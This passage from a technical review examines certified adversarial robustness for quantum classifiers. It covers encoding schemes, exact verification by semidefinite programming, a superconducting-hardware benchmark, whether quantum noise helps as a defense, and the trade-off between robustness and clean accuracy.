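Some circuits encode the same feature several times to make the classifier more expressive. Saxena and colleagues study a scheme in which four qubits rotate by x, 2x, 4x and 8x. If each qubit starts in an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩, a floor of 0.8 certifies a change in x of only about 0.10. If the qubits start out entangled, the limit can be as low as 0.927/15, or 0.062, because the four rotations can then add up. With trained gates between the encoding steps, the distance depends on the whole circuit and has no such simple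 formula. Saxena and colleagues obtain a general bound by adding noise to the encoding.

If a classical layer precedes the quantum circuit, the radius needs another conversion. In their MNIST experiment, Saxena and colleagues used a linear layer to reduce each image of a 0 or a 1 to six numbers, which they encoded on three qubits. They certified a radius for the six numbers, then divided it by the layer's spectral norm to get a radius for the image. With a suitable amount of noise, almost 90% of the 1,000 test images received a certificate at an l2 radius of 0.15.

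Amplitude encoding gives a completely different result. As noted earlier, the trace distance is then at most the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, ‖x‖₂. The certified l2 radius is therefore

‖x‖₂ · √(1 − floor).

If the root mean square brightness of 784 pixels is 0.3, the image has length 8.4. A fidelity floor of 0.8 then certifies an l2 radius of 3.76, which allows every pixel to change by 0.13. The certificate also covers multiplying the whole image by any positive factor, because this does not change the state.

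With the same p_A of 0.9, amplitude encoding thus certifies a change per pixel about twelve times as large as angle encoding does. Angle encoding may still be the better choice, because a p_A of 0.9 may be harder to reach with amplitude encoding. By step 1 of the proof by Guan and colleagues, two images from different classes in a two-class problem can both reach a probability of 0.9 for their own class only if their states have a fidelity of at most (2√0.09)² = 0.36. Images that share many bright pixels often have a higher fidelity than that under amplitude encoding, and then no circuit can classify both with this much confidence.

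The opposite extreme is to store each bit of the input as |0⟩ or |1⟩. As the eight-bit pixel showed, the certificate then covers no change to the input. *The Quantum Wasserstein Distance of Order 1* (2020) proposes a different distance, which equals the number of differing bits when both states come from bit strings. This distance measures the size of a perturbation more sensibly, but it does not by itself give a certificate, because a classifier may still base its decision on the one bit that changed.

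One might try to enlarge the radius by shrinking the encoding, so that the states of different inputs lie closer together. *Robust data encodings for quantum classifiers* (2020) notes that the set of robust inputs is largest when every input leads to the same state, but then a classifier cannot learn anything. A less extreme example shows how the gain disappears. Suppose a single feature x between 0 and 1 rotates one qubit by an angle c·x, and the classifier has to separate x = 0 from x = 1. For c up to 180°, the best decision boundary is halfway, at c/2, which gives

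p_A = ½(1 + sin(c/2)).

The certified angle is arcsin(2p_A − 1) = c/2, so the certified change in x is ½ for every c. A smaller c moves the states closer together, but it also lowers p_A by exactly enough to cancel the gain.

With a finite number of shots, shrinking the encoding reduces the certified radius. For 1,000 shots, α = 0.001 and observed shares equal to the true probabilities, Hoeffding's inequality gives a certified radius in x of 0.34 for c = 180° and 0.16 for c = 20°. For c = 10°, p_A is only 0.54, and the procedure abstains.

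## Exact radii for known circuits, and a test on quantum hardware

For a known circuit, the exact radius can be larger than any bound computed from the class probabilities alone. For example, suppose two one-qubit classifiers both return A with probability 0.9 for the state |0⟩. The first measures the qubit along a tilted axis without error, and a perturbed state with an infidelity of 0.2 can produce a tie. The second checks whether the qubit is 0 or 1, but its detector is wrong 10% of the time. It returns A with probability 0.1 + 0.8F, where F is the fidelity of the perturbed state with |0⟩, so a tie requires an infidelity of 0.5. The closed-form bound of Guan and colleagues is 0.2 for both classifiers.

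### The nearest misclassified state

To find the exact radius, Guan and colleagues search for the nearest state that the circuit assigns to another class. As before, σ is the clean state, ρ the perturbed state and Λ_k the matrix for the outcome "class k". For each class k other than A, they solve

minimize 1 − F(σ, ρ), subject to Tr((Λ_A − Λ_k)ρ) ≤ 0,

where ρ ranges over all density operators. The smallest result is the exact radius, and the ρ that achieves it is an adversarial example. If no state satisfies the constraint for any k, the radius is infinite.

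This is a semidefinite program because circuits and measurements act linearly on density operators. If class k is at least as likely as A for two states, the same holds for every mixture of them. The region to search is therefore convex, so any locally nearest point is also the nearest overall. Neural networks lack this property, since a network may classify two images as cats but their average as a dog. Exact verification of ReLU networks, as with Reluplex, can therefore require a search through exponentially many cases.

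Even when the circuit is known, the program cannot find a radius larger than the closed-form bound if the clean state is pure, the circuit has no noise, and the measurement is projective, meaning that every Λ_k is a projection. In that case, the clean state is a sum of orthogonal parts, one for each class, with lengths √p_A, √p_B and so on. Averaging the first two lengths, as in the earlier example with four classes, gives a tied state at the closed-form bound, so the bound is the exact radius.

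### Cost and screening

For each class, a standard solver takes time proportional to N^6.5, where N = 2ⁿ is the dimension of the state space of n qubits. Each extra qubit multiplies the time by about 90, and ten extra qubits multiply it by about 4 × 10¹⁹. So although ReLU verification is NP-complete, large quantum classifiers are not necessarily easier to verify than large neural networks.

Guan and colleagues avoid running most of the programs by first computing the closed-form bound for every input, then running the program only where the bound falls short of the required radius. One test used 800 one-qubit states in two classes, centered on states only 13° apart on the Bloch sphere. At a required infidelity of 0.001, the bound certified 705 states in 0.005 seconds. Running the program on the other 95 showed that 15 were robust and 80 were not, and brought the total time to 1.3 seconds.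 This raised the share of states certified as robust from 88.1% to 90.0%.

The 15 extra certificates are probably numerical errors. The inputs were pure, and the circuit was a single rotation followed by a measurement of 0 or 1, so the bound was the exact radius and all 95 states should have failed. The bound certified 88% of the states at an infidelity of 0.001 and 76% at 0.002. At that rate, an error of about 0.00015 in the solver's answers would account for 15 states. Solvers for semidefinite programs return approximate answers, so a sound verifier needs a safety margin or a separate check of each answer.

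### Pure states and encoded images

An attacker who can prepare only pure states has fewer options, but searching them seems harder because the set of allowed states is no longer convex: a mixture of two pure states is generally not pure. Guan and colleagues write this version as an optimization problem with quadratic constraints, a type that is NP-hard in general. They leave open whether their special case can be solved in polynomial time.

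If the clean state is pure, the nearest misclassified pure state is as far away as the nearest misclassified mixed state, and the semidefinite program gives that distance. Each state has a fidelity with the clean state and a lead of class A over class k. By the Toeplitz-Hausdorff theorem, the pairs of these two numbers that pure states can produce form a convex set. Every mixed state therefore has a pure counterpart with the same fidelity and the same lead.

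Assolini, Marzari and colleagues (2025) proved in *Formal Verification of Variational Quantum Circuits* that verification becomes NP-hard when the attacker can change only a classical input, such as an image. Their proof again uses the 3-SAT puzzle. Rotating a qubit by 0 or 180° sets it to |0⟩ or |1⟩, which represents a false or true variable, and the circuit then evaluates the puzzle's formula. Finding an input that changes the output amounts to solving the puzzle. Linearity does not make this easier, because a mixture of two encoded inputs is usually not itself an encoded input.

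Assolini and colleagues propose interval arithmetic for this case, but it is as loose here as it was for neural networks. In their example, a two-qubit circuit receives the features 6.0 and 2.7 as rotation angles in radians and returns class 1 with probability 0.73. If each feature can change by 0.5, interval arithmetic puts the probability of class 1 between 0.41 and 1.22, and that of class 0 between 0.13 and 0.64. These ranges overlap, so the method gives no certificate. A direct calculation shows that the probability of class 1 stays between 0.67 and 0.76. The intervals are too wide because they are computed for each amplitude separately, without the constraint that the squared amplitudes add up to 1. The closed-form bound uses this constraint and certifies changes of up to 0.34 in both features.

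### VeriQR

In *VeriQR*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2024) turned the screening step and the exact programs into a software tool. It reads a circuit in a standard format, optionally adds noise, and reports the share of inputs that are robust at a chosen infidelity, along with any adversarial examples it finds. The table shows results for circuits without noise.

| Task | Qubits | Infidelity | Robust by the bound | Robust by the exact method | Time, bound | Time, exact |
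|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions of the Bloch sphere | 1 | 0.001 | 88.1% | 90.0% | 0.004 s | 2.4 s |
| Iris species | 4 | 0.005 | 98.8% | 100% | 0.001 s | 0.5 s |
| Phases of a magnetic material | 4 | 0.005 | 86.4% | 100% | 0.004 s | 6.5 s |
| Phases of a magnetic material | 8 | 0.005 | 98.4% | 100% | 0.04 s | 2.3 s |
| T-shirts and ankle boots | 8 | 0.001 | 90.6% | 97.4% | 0.04 s | 25.4 s |
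| Handwritten 1s and 3s | 8 | 0.003 | 93.8% | 96.0% | 0.05 s | 18.5 s |

Lin and colleagues say the two methods differ because the bound is loose. But the two should agree for pure inputs, noiseless circuits and projective measurements. If these classifiers fit that description, the higher figures are wrong, and they need an independent check before anyone relies on them. Adding noise to the circuits never raised the exact share. For example, a 5% bit-flip rate lowered the share for clothing images from 97.4% to 96.7%.

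Without further optimizations, the tool can handle only about eight qubits. It reaches 20 by using a Lipschitz constant K for the whole classifier instead. K is the largest change in the outcome distribution per unit of trace distance between two input states, and is at most 1. Dividing the Hölder bound by K gives a larger certified trace distance when K is below 1. The smallest K among the 20-qubit examples was 0.835, which for p_A = 0.9 would increase the certified trace distance from 0.40 to 0.48.

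For these larger circuits, VeriQR uses a tensor network, which represents the circuit as many small linked arrays instead of one huge matrix. With 16 and 20 qubits, the ordinary calculation exceeded a two-hour limit, while the tensor network took between 34 seconds and 77 minutes. In 27 of the 28 smaller cases that both methods completed, the tensor network gave a slightly lower Lipschitz constant K, by up to 0.025. If K is too low, the certified distance is too large, so if the ordinary results are correct, the tensor-network results are not safe to use for certificates.

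### A benchmark on 20 superconducting qubits

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, compared the closed-form bound with actual attacks. They used 20 qubits of a 72-qubit chip and a circuit with 40 layers of gates and 181 trainable parameters. They determined the class by measuring a single output qubit.

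The circuit learned two tasks. In the first, it distinguished images of the handwritten letters Q and T with 96% accuracy on 100 test images. In the second, the experimenters prepared cluster states, which are entangled states of a row of qubits, and rotated the qubits. The circuit correctly classified every test state by whether the rotation was small (up to 67.5°) or large (at least 112.5°).

In the attack, Zhang and colleagues first measured which parts of the input most influenced the output, then changed only those parts, which were about 15% of the pixels for letters and the rotation angles of eight qubits for cluster states. They increased the change until the two classes were tied, and reconstructed the state of the output qubit along the way. They did this for ten randomly chosen inputs per task, five from each class. On average, the infidelity at the tie exceeded the closed-form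 bound by only 0.00296 for letters and 0.00325 for cluster states. They conclude that the attack is close to optimal and that the experiment confirms the bound is tight.

### What the small gap shows

The conclusion depends on where the infidelity was measured. Guan and Ying present the measured value as an upper bound on the robust radius, which requires the infidelity between the clean and adversarial inputs. The main text of the paper defines the infidelity as a distance between input states, but the supplement defines both states as those of the output qubit alone. No circuit can make two states easier to tell apart, so the infidelity between the inputs is at least as large as the one measured at the output and may be much larger.

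A small gap is also easy to get at the output. If the output qubit behaves like a biased coin, with no quantum coherence, and the attack changes its probability of outcome 0 from 0.9 to 0.5, the infidelity between the two states is exactly 0.2, which equals the bound. This is true whether the attacker changed one pixel or all of them. Noise and entanglement with 19 other qubits can easily leave an output qubit with almost no coherence.

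A large gap is still possible. For example, a pure output state with the same initial probability starts at θ = 37°. The infidelity is 0.2 if it moves to the tie at θ = 90°, but 0.8 if it goes the other way around to the tie at θ = −90°. The experiment therefore shows that the output qubit moved to the tie almost as directly as possible, but not that the attack found the nearest adversarial input.

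A proper comparison would be possible for the cluster states. The closed-form bound applies to their input because it enters at the start of the circuit. For ideal states, one can also calculate the infidelity that the attack causes in the input. Rotating each of the eight qubits by an additional angle δ gives a fidelity of cos¹⁶(δ/2). If δ is half a radian, the infidelity between the inputs is already 0.40, regardless of what is measured on the output qubit.

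No such comparison exists for the letters. The 169 pixels of each image set the angles of gates throughout the circuit, and every run starts from the same state. Changing a pixel therefore changes the circuit, while the initial states of any two images have infidelity 0. The bound still gives the distance the output state has to move before the prediction changes, but not a radius in pixels.

A limit on how far the state can move gives a crude limit on changes to the gate angles. Changing one gate's angle by δ moves the state by at most δ/2, measured by the angle whose squared cosine is the fidelity, and in the worst case these movements add up. For p_A = 0.9, the prediction is safe as long as the changes to all the gate angles total less than 0.927 radians. If the attacker changes all 169 pixels equally, this allows only about 0.0055 radians per pixel.

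The certificates also apply to a classifier with perfect readout, because Zhang and colleagues corrected the measured probabilities for detector errors. With the average error rates of their 20 qubits, a true probability of 0.9 for outcome 0 would appear as 0.873 before correction. Without this correction, the bound would be 0.167 instead of 0.2, a difference about ten times as large as the reported gap.

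### Adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues then retrained both classifiers on batches in which half the examples were attacked. The letter classifier reached 87% accuracy on attacked letters and 88% on unaltered ones, compared with 96% on test images before retraining. The cluster-state classifier reached 100% on both attacked and unaltered states.

Guan and Ying report that retraining also raised the average bound for the weakest inputs, the 20% with the lowest bounds under ordinary training, by a factor of 4.22 for letters and 4.74 for cluster states. The bound grows quickly when the classes are nearly tied, so an increase in p_A from 0.6 to 0.7 is enough to quadruple it. Part of the gain may also come from how the inputs were selected. A retrained classifier has different weak points, so the inputs that were weakest for the old one will tend to have higher bounds under the new one.

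### The comparison with a classical network

The most striking claim in the paper is that the quantum classifier was over 64 times as robust as a classical neural network on the letters. This figure compares scores, not radii. Zhang and colleagues measure how much an attack changes the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), per unit of perturbation. They call this the sensitivity S, and the robustness score is the average of

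1 / (1 + e^S).

A classifier that does not respond to the attack scores 0.5, and the score approaches 0 as the sensitivity grows. With ordinary training, the quantum classifier scored 0.0089 on letters, so the classical network must have scored about 0.00014. If all inputs had the same sensitivity, these scores would correspond to sensitivities of 4.7 and 8.9, which differ by less than a factor of two. The exponential in the formula turns that difference into a factor of 64 between the scores. The classical network also received smaller images, 81 pixels instead of 169.

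To find out whether the quantum design itself caused the advantage on the chip, Zhang and colleagues simulated three-qubit classifiers without noise and compared them with classical networks of similar size. They tested ten sizes, from about 160 to 1,600 parameters. The quantum classifier scored higher at five sizes and lower at the other five, and the averages were almost equal, at 0.080 and 0.079. They conclude that the advantage comes from hardware noise, which makes the output respond less to any change in the input.

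Their scores do not fit this explanation well. In the simulation, a classical network with 167 parameters scored 0.075, more than 500 times what the 64-fold claim implies for a network of that size. On the noisy chip, the quantum classifier scored 0.0089 after ordinary training, well below the noiseless average of 0.080. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the noiseless scores with the 0.33 that the chip reached after adversarial training, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

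## Whether noise makes a quantum classifier more robust

Before Zhang and colleagues credited noise with protecting a quantum classifier, *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* (Du, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) had proposed using the noise of present-day quantum computers as a defense and derived a certified radius that grows with the noise. Others have since found larger radii and tried other kinds of noise. The formulas for depolarizing noise, the kind that Du and colleagues used, are correct. But with an ordinary two-class readout, this noise changes no prediction, so it cannot change the distance to the nearest state with a different prediction.

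### A radius from quantum differential privacy

Depolarizing noise has probability p of replacing a state with the completely random state, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For a system of dimension D, it turns a state σ into (1 − p)σ + pI/D. The noise can occur after any gate, but only its total strength matters, because gates leave the completely random state unchanged. For example, ten noise steps of 2% each amount to p = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

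Suppose a classifier reads one of two classes from a single qubit, and let y be the probability of class A without noise. With noise, it is

p_A = (1 − p)y + p/2.

Du and colleagues use a quantum version of the differential privacy inequality behind PixelDP, without the additive term γ. Their proof has three steps:

1. With noise, each class has a probability of at least p/2, whatever the input state.
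2. A perturbation with trace distance T changes this probability by at most (1 − p)T. It therefore multiplies or divides it by at most e^ε = 1 + 2(1 − p)T/p.
3. As with PixelDP, class A stays ahead if p_A > e^(2ε)·p_B.

Solving for T gives the certified radius

T < p/(2(1 − p)) · (√(p_A/p_B) − 1),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities with the noise switched on. For p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.11 at p = 0.1 and 0.25 at p = 0.2.

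The formula does not contain the number of qubits. Du and colleagues point out that this seems to contradict Liu and Wittek, who found that robustness declines with dimension. They explain that their result applies only to inputs with a sufficiently high p_A, which few uniformly random states have. The Hölder bound doesn't depend on dimension either, so the noise is not the reason the formula is independent of it.

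The independence also disappears if a class corresponds to a single outcome of many qubits. Du and colleagues discuss a kernel classifier that returns class A only if all n qubits read 0. The guaranteed minimum in step 1 is then p/2ⁿ instead of p/2, so for ten qubits the radius is 512 times smaller.

They also see an advantage over classical networks. The classical bound in their comparison applies to noise added inside the network, so it depends on how strongly the earlier layers stretch distances, which is hard to compute. But the radius that Cohen and colleagues derived in 2019 avoids this problem, because their method adds noise directly to the input.

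### Larger radii for the same noise

Weber and colleagues applied their testing condition to depolarized states. For pure states of one qubit and two classes, they obtained the radius

T < √(½ − √g/(1 − p)), where g = ½·(2p_A(1 − p_A) − p(1 − p/2)).

A second formula takes over when p_A is close to the highest value that the noise allows. They also adapted the Hölder bound. The noise shrinks every trace distance by the factor 1 − p, so the bound becomes

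T < (2p_A − 1)/(2(1 − p)).

For p_A = 0.82, adding noise with p = 0.2 raises the testing radius from 0.34 to 0.447 and the Hölder radius from 0.32 to 0.40. The privacy radius is only 0.14 because step 2 of its proof uses p/2 as the probability of each class, although class A's probability is far higher.

### The same classifier with and without noise

These comparisons hold p_A fixed while p changes, but noise lowers p_A. To have p_A = 0.9, a classifier needs a clean probability y of 0.944 at p = 0.1 and of 1 at p = 0.2. The radii of 0.11 and 0.25 therefore belong to different classifiers, and the second is more certain without noise.

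To see what noise does to one classifier, we have to hold y fixed. The probability (1 − p)y + p/2 is above ½ exactly when y is above ½, so noise does not change the prediction for any input state. Du and colleagues prove this and present it as evidence that the defense does not reduce accuracy. It also means that an adversarial example for the noiseless classifier still fools the noisy one.

Substituting the formula for p_A into the radius of Weber and colleagues gives g = (1 − p)²·y(1 − y). The factor 1 − p cancels, which leaves

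T < √(½ − √(y(1 − y))).

This is the radius without noise. The Hölder radius also reduces to y − ½. The table is for a classifier with y = 0.9. The last column gives the Hölder radius computed from 1,000 shots, using Hoeffding's inequality with a failure probability of 0.001 and assuming that the observed shares equal the true probabilities.

| Noise p | p_A with noise | Privacy radius | Hölder radius | Testing radius, one qubit | Hölder radius from 1,000 shots |
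|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.447 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.447 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.447 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.11 |

Only the privacy radius grows as noise increases. It approaches 0.40 as p approaches 1 but never exceeds it, so the growth comes from a loose bound tightening. The testing radius eventually shrinks, because a p_A of 0.58 under strong noise is also consistent with less balanced measurements, some of which fail under smaller perturbations. With a limited number of shots, noise of any strength reduces the certified radius. Keeping the same precision takes 1/(1 − p)² times as many shots, or 25 times as many at p = 0.8.

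A user also has to know how strong the noise is, because overestimating it could make the certificate false. If y = 0.9 and p is really 0.1, then p_A is 0.86 and the Hölder radius is 0.40. Someone who believes that p is 0.3 would compute a radius of 0.51.

The calculation assumes that the matrices Λ_A and Λ_B for the two classes have equal traces, as they do when the class is read from one qubit. If a one-qubit classifier meets this condition, its decision boundary is a flat disk through the center of the Bloch sphere. Depolarizing noise moves every state straight toward the center, so no state crosses the disk.

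Gaussian smoothing can move the boundary, whereas depolarizing noise only rescales the class probabilities around ½. In the earlier one-dimensional example, smoothing removed the interval in which the base classifier returned B.

### Apparent gains in small experiments

Du and colleagues tested their defense in simulation on the Iris dataset, a table of flower measurements. A two-qubit circuit learned to separate two species and classified all 40 test flowers correctly. For one of these flowers, y was 0.589, and noise with p = 0.5 lowered it to 0.545. The privacy bound then certifies a trace distance of 0.047, compared with 0.089 from the Hölder bound without noise.

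When the attack was allowed a distance of 0.2, it lowered the noisy probability to 0.494 and changed the prediction. Removing the effect of the noise gives a clean probability of 0.488, so the same altered input would also have changed the noiseless classifier's prediction.

Another of their simulations does show a gain. With 300 shots per input, accuracy fell to zero at an attack size of 0.4 without noise, but stayed above zero with p = 0.5 and p = 0.8. Chance can explain this. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.4, that class wins a majority of 300 noiseless shots less than 0.1% of the time. Noise with p = 0.8 raises the probability to 0.48, and the class then wins a majority by chance in almost a quarter of cases. The same noise makes the classifier fail about a quarter of the time on an unattacked input whose correct class had a probability of 0.6 before the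 noise.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) shows that depolarizing noise changes the accuracy of a single-shot classifier from A to (1 − p)A + p/2. On average, the noise therefore helps only when A is below 50%. At p = 0.2, an accuracy of 90% falls to 82%, while an accuracy of 30% under attack rises to 34%.

In *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor*, Jin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) applied the privacy formula to 100 handwritten 0s and 1s classified with a single barium ion. They found a trend similar to the theoretical one, with deviations they attribute to bit flips and phase flips. But as with the letters of Zhang and colleagues, the pixels set gate angles throughout the circuit, so a radius for the input state does not give one for the image.

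Their accuracy figures allow a more direct comparison. They attacked two designs, each on two and on three digits, without noise and with their device's noise, which was real in one case and simulated in the others. Noise changed the accuracy under attack from 45.1% to 45.2%, from 48% to 44%, from 90% to 88%, and from 82% to 78.1%. On two digits, a design that processes small patches of the image had the higher accuracy, and it had the same advantage without noise.

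### Random rotations

Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples Through Quantum Noise*, rotate each of the n input qubits about the x-axis of the Bloch sphere by a random angle. If the tangent of every angle is at least t, they give the radius

T < (√(p_A/p_B) − 1)·tⁿ.

They also require the clean probability of the predicted class to exceed (1 + h)ⁿ/2, where h limits the size of the tangents. Together, the two conditions make the certified radius very small. If the clean and noisy probabilities are both 0.9, the radius is at most 0.02 for three qubits and about 10⁻¹² for ten.

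The proof also wrongly assumes that the rotations give every class some minimum probability. A counterexample is a classifier that checks whether a single qubit is in the θ = 90° state or the orthogonal one. Both states lie on the rotation axis, so the rotations don't affect the result. For p_A = 0.9 and tangents between 0.5 and 0.6, the formula guarantees the prediction for every state at a trace distance below 1 from the input. But the orthogonal state is at a distance of 0.95, and the classifier always assigns it to the other class.

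The three-qubit experiment by Huang and colleagues does not test the certified radius, because they set t to 0, which makes the radius zero, and measured accuracy only on unattacked inputs. They found that small rotations hardly affected accuracy.

### Tests with up to ten classes

Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023), in *Quantum Neural Networks Under Depolarization Noise*, tested the defense on seven tasks. They trained circuits without noise, then added depolarizing noise and attacked them with gradient methods. They computed the class probabilities exactly, so the results had no sampling error from a limited number of shots.

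Noise raised accuracy under attack for the Iris, breast cancer and diabetes data, but mostly for large attacks that had already reduced accuracy to around 50% or below. It brought no clear gain in distinguishing handwritten 1s from 9s, and no gain with four or ten digit classes. For two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, weak noise raised accuracy under attack from 56% to 58% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.5% to 79%. These changes amount to four and seven of the 200 test images.

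With stronger noise, accuracy on the photographs was 49% both with and without an attack, which suggests that the circuit returned the same class for every image. Such a classifier is useless, but it is perfectly robust because no attack can change its output. Its accuracy therefore stays at about 50% under any attack, which may explain why noise seemed to help where the original classifier had fallen below that level.

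Winderl and colleagues also computed the average privacy radius on each test set:

| Task | Clean accuracy without noise | Radius, noise setting 0.1 | Radius, noise setting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two species | 100% | 0.042 | 0.060 |
| Breast cancer | 91.2% | 0.062 | 0.052 |
| Diabetes | 67.1% | 0.0045 | 0.0044 |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 99.6% | 0.024 | 0.0015 |
| Four digits | 90.4% | 0.010 | 0.0004 |
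| Ten digits | 80.0% | 0.002 | below 0 |

Winderl and colleagues conclude that more noise reduces the certified distance in practice, contrary to what Du and colleagues suggested. The contradiction is probably smaller than it looks. If all images of 1s and 9s had the same score, the formula would predict an increase from 0.024 to about 0.11. The reported 0.0015 requires an average p_A of about 0.5015, so the noise must have erased nearly all the signal. Winderl and colleagues inserted several noise channels, and their noise setting is not the p of the formula. By their definition, a setting of 0.75 randomizes a qubit completely, and their highest setting, 0.9, reverses the qubit's direction on the Bloch sphere. The negative averages come from misclassified images, which should count as having no certificate.

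Like noise, adversarial training and training on randomly altered images brought no significant improvement on the digits. The noise result is evidence against an easy benefit from noise, but it may also reflect the limits of these particular circuits.

### Noise that does change predictions

Noise acting on the whole state at once, as in the proof of Du and colleagues, could not have changed any prediction in the two-class tasks, but noise on individual qubits can change predictions. Suppose each outcome of measuring two qubits stands for a different class, and an input gives 00 with probability 38%, 10 with 31% and 11 with 31%. Depolarizing noise of strength 0.5 on each qubit flips each bit 25% of the time. Outcome 10 then becomes the most likely, at 30.4% compared with 29.1% for 00, because a single flip turns either 00 or 11 into 10. Winderl and colleagues suspected that noise favors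 the runner-up in this way, but left the question to future work.

Noise also changes the kernel classifier's predictions, even when it acts on the whole state. It adds almost nothing to the probability of the single outcome that represents class A. At p = 0.2, an input's y falls from 0.6 to 0.48 and its prediction switches to class B, so the lemma that predictions never change does not apply to this classifier.

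Other noise can shift robustness from one class to another. If a qubit decays to |0⟩ with probability 0.2 before the measurement, the clean probability of outcome 0 at the decision boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.375. An input with a clean probability of 0.9 for its own class then has a certified trace distance of 0.525 if it belongs to class 0, but only 0.275 if it belongs to class 1. Without the decay, both distances would be 0.40.

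Training under noise could help too, because it changes the circuit's parameters. A common loss is −ln of the correct class's probability. Without noise this loss has no upper limit, but with noise it cannot exceed ln(2/p), which is about 2.3 at p = 0.2. Training then gives less weight to a few badly misclassified examples, which might enlarge the margins of the others or merely lower accuracy. Du and colleagues and Winderl and colleagues added noise after training, so their experiments cannot show which happens. Liu warns that preparing for one kind of noise can hurt performance under another, though in her example this happens only if bit flips occur more than half of the time and so reverse most answers.

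### Making attacks harder to find

Depolarizing noise shrinks the gradients that an attacker follows, so an attacker who has to estimate them from shots needs more shots, again by a factor of 1/(1 − p)². But in a two-class task the gradient keeps its direction, and an attacker who can simulate the circuit can leave out the noise.

*Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings* (2022) hides the gradient more thoroughly. The defender scrambles the input state with a random circuit of about n² gates for n qubits, chosen from a secret codebook. For an attacker who does not know the circuit, gradients become exponentially small as qubits are added. Winderl and colleagues note that this assumes the attack acts on quantum states rather than on the image before encoding.

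Scrambling does not change the fidelity or trace distance between two states, so it does not improve the certificates computed from them. Its protection depends on the attacker not knowing the scrambling and using gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated most of the classical defenses that relied on obstructing gradients, and Jin and colleagues attacked without gradients by evolving altered images through random mutation and selection.

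The 2026 survey by Razavi-Far and colleagues still presents depolarizing noise and randomized encoding as defenses. *Adversarial Robustness in Distributed Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) lists random rotations and random encoders as ways to certify robustness through differential privacy.

Two papers from 2026 combine classical noise on the input with depolarizing noise in the circuit. *QUPID* (2026) applies this to anomaly detection in power grids, and *Guaranteeing Privacy in Hybrid Quantum Learning through Theoretical Mechanisms* (2026) applies it to images. The depolarizing noise can strengthen the privacy guarantee. But in a two-class task with a one-qubit readout, it does not change which class wins on average over the input noise, so any gain in the robustness of the predictions has to come from the input noise. The second paper adds the same kind of input noise to its classical baselines,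 which makes the comparison fairer.

*QShield* (2026) goes further and compares any gain from a hybrid network with the results of classical replacements retrained several times. It also points out that the attacker of such a network changes the image, while the quantum circuit receives only features computed from that image. A classical prediction also contributes to the final answer. Even a correct radius for the quantum state would therefore cover only part of the classifier.

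## Why a larger radius can cost clean accuracy

Classifiers with large certified radii usually misclassify more unperturbed inputs than ordinary classifiers do. One possible reason is that, for some tasks, the data allow no classifier to be both highly accurate and robust. In other tasks such a classifier exists, but the learning method fails to find it. Some proofs, such as those from smoothing, also require a change to the classifier that lowers its accuracy.

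### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, count an input as a robust error if the classifier gets it wrong or if some perturbation within a chosen radius r makes it wrong. They split the rate of such errors into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within r of its decision boundary. Certified accuracy can be lower than robust accuracy because the method may fail to certify some robust inputs. If a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 images, another 15 are labeled correctly but lie within r of the boundary, and 5 more are robust but uncertified, then clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy is 75% and certified accuracy is 70%.

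Moving the boundary away from the inputs lowers the boundary error but can raise the clean error. In an extreme example from the same paper, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two classes alternate in stripes of width r. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but every input lies within r of the boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always returns the same class has a clean error and a robust error of 50%. No classifier has a lower robust error, because each input can be paired with the one at distance r in the neighboring stripe, and a classifier can be robustly right about at most one input in each pair. To be robustly right about one, it must return the same class for the other, which belongs to the other class.

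TRADES, the paper's training method, minimizes the loss on clean images plus a penalty for any difference between the scores of clean and attacked images. In the stripe example, a small penalty produces the classifier that follows the stripes, and a large one produces the constant classifier.

Liu relates clean accuracy A to accuracy under a given perturbation in another way. If the perturbation leaves a share s of the predictions unchanged, the accuracy under perturbation is

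A·s + (1 − A)(1 − s).

When s is below ½, this falls as A rises. For two classes, the formula holds if right and wrong predictions are equally likely to change. But an attacker tries to change only the right ones, so splitting the error into clean and boundary error is more useful for attacks.

### Many weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which the trade-off comes entirely from the data. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability and has two kinds of features:

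- One strong feature equals the class with probability p, for instance 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is η times the class.

Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03 times the class. The average then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The same attack cannot flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only it is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

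Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the two advantages. After the attack, an input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unperturbed input of the other class with a wrong strong feature. The classifier has to treat both alike, so whenever it is right about one, it is wrong about the other. The strong feature is correct in 95% of attacked inputs but wrong in only 5% of unperturbed ones. Each percentage point of clean error can therefore buy at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. In general,

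robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. To reach 95% robust accuracy, a classifier has to ignore the weak features, which lowers its clean accuracy to 95%. More data or better training cannot change the bound, because it applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distributions.

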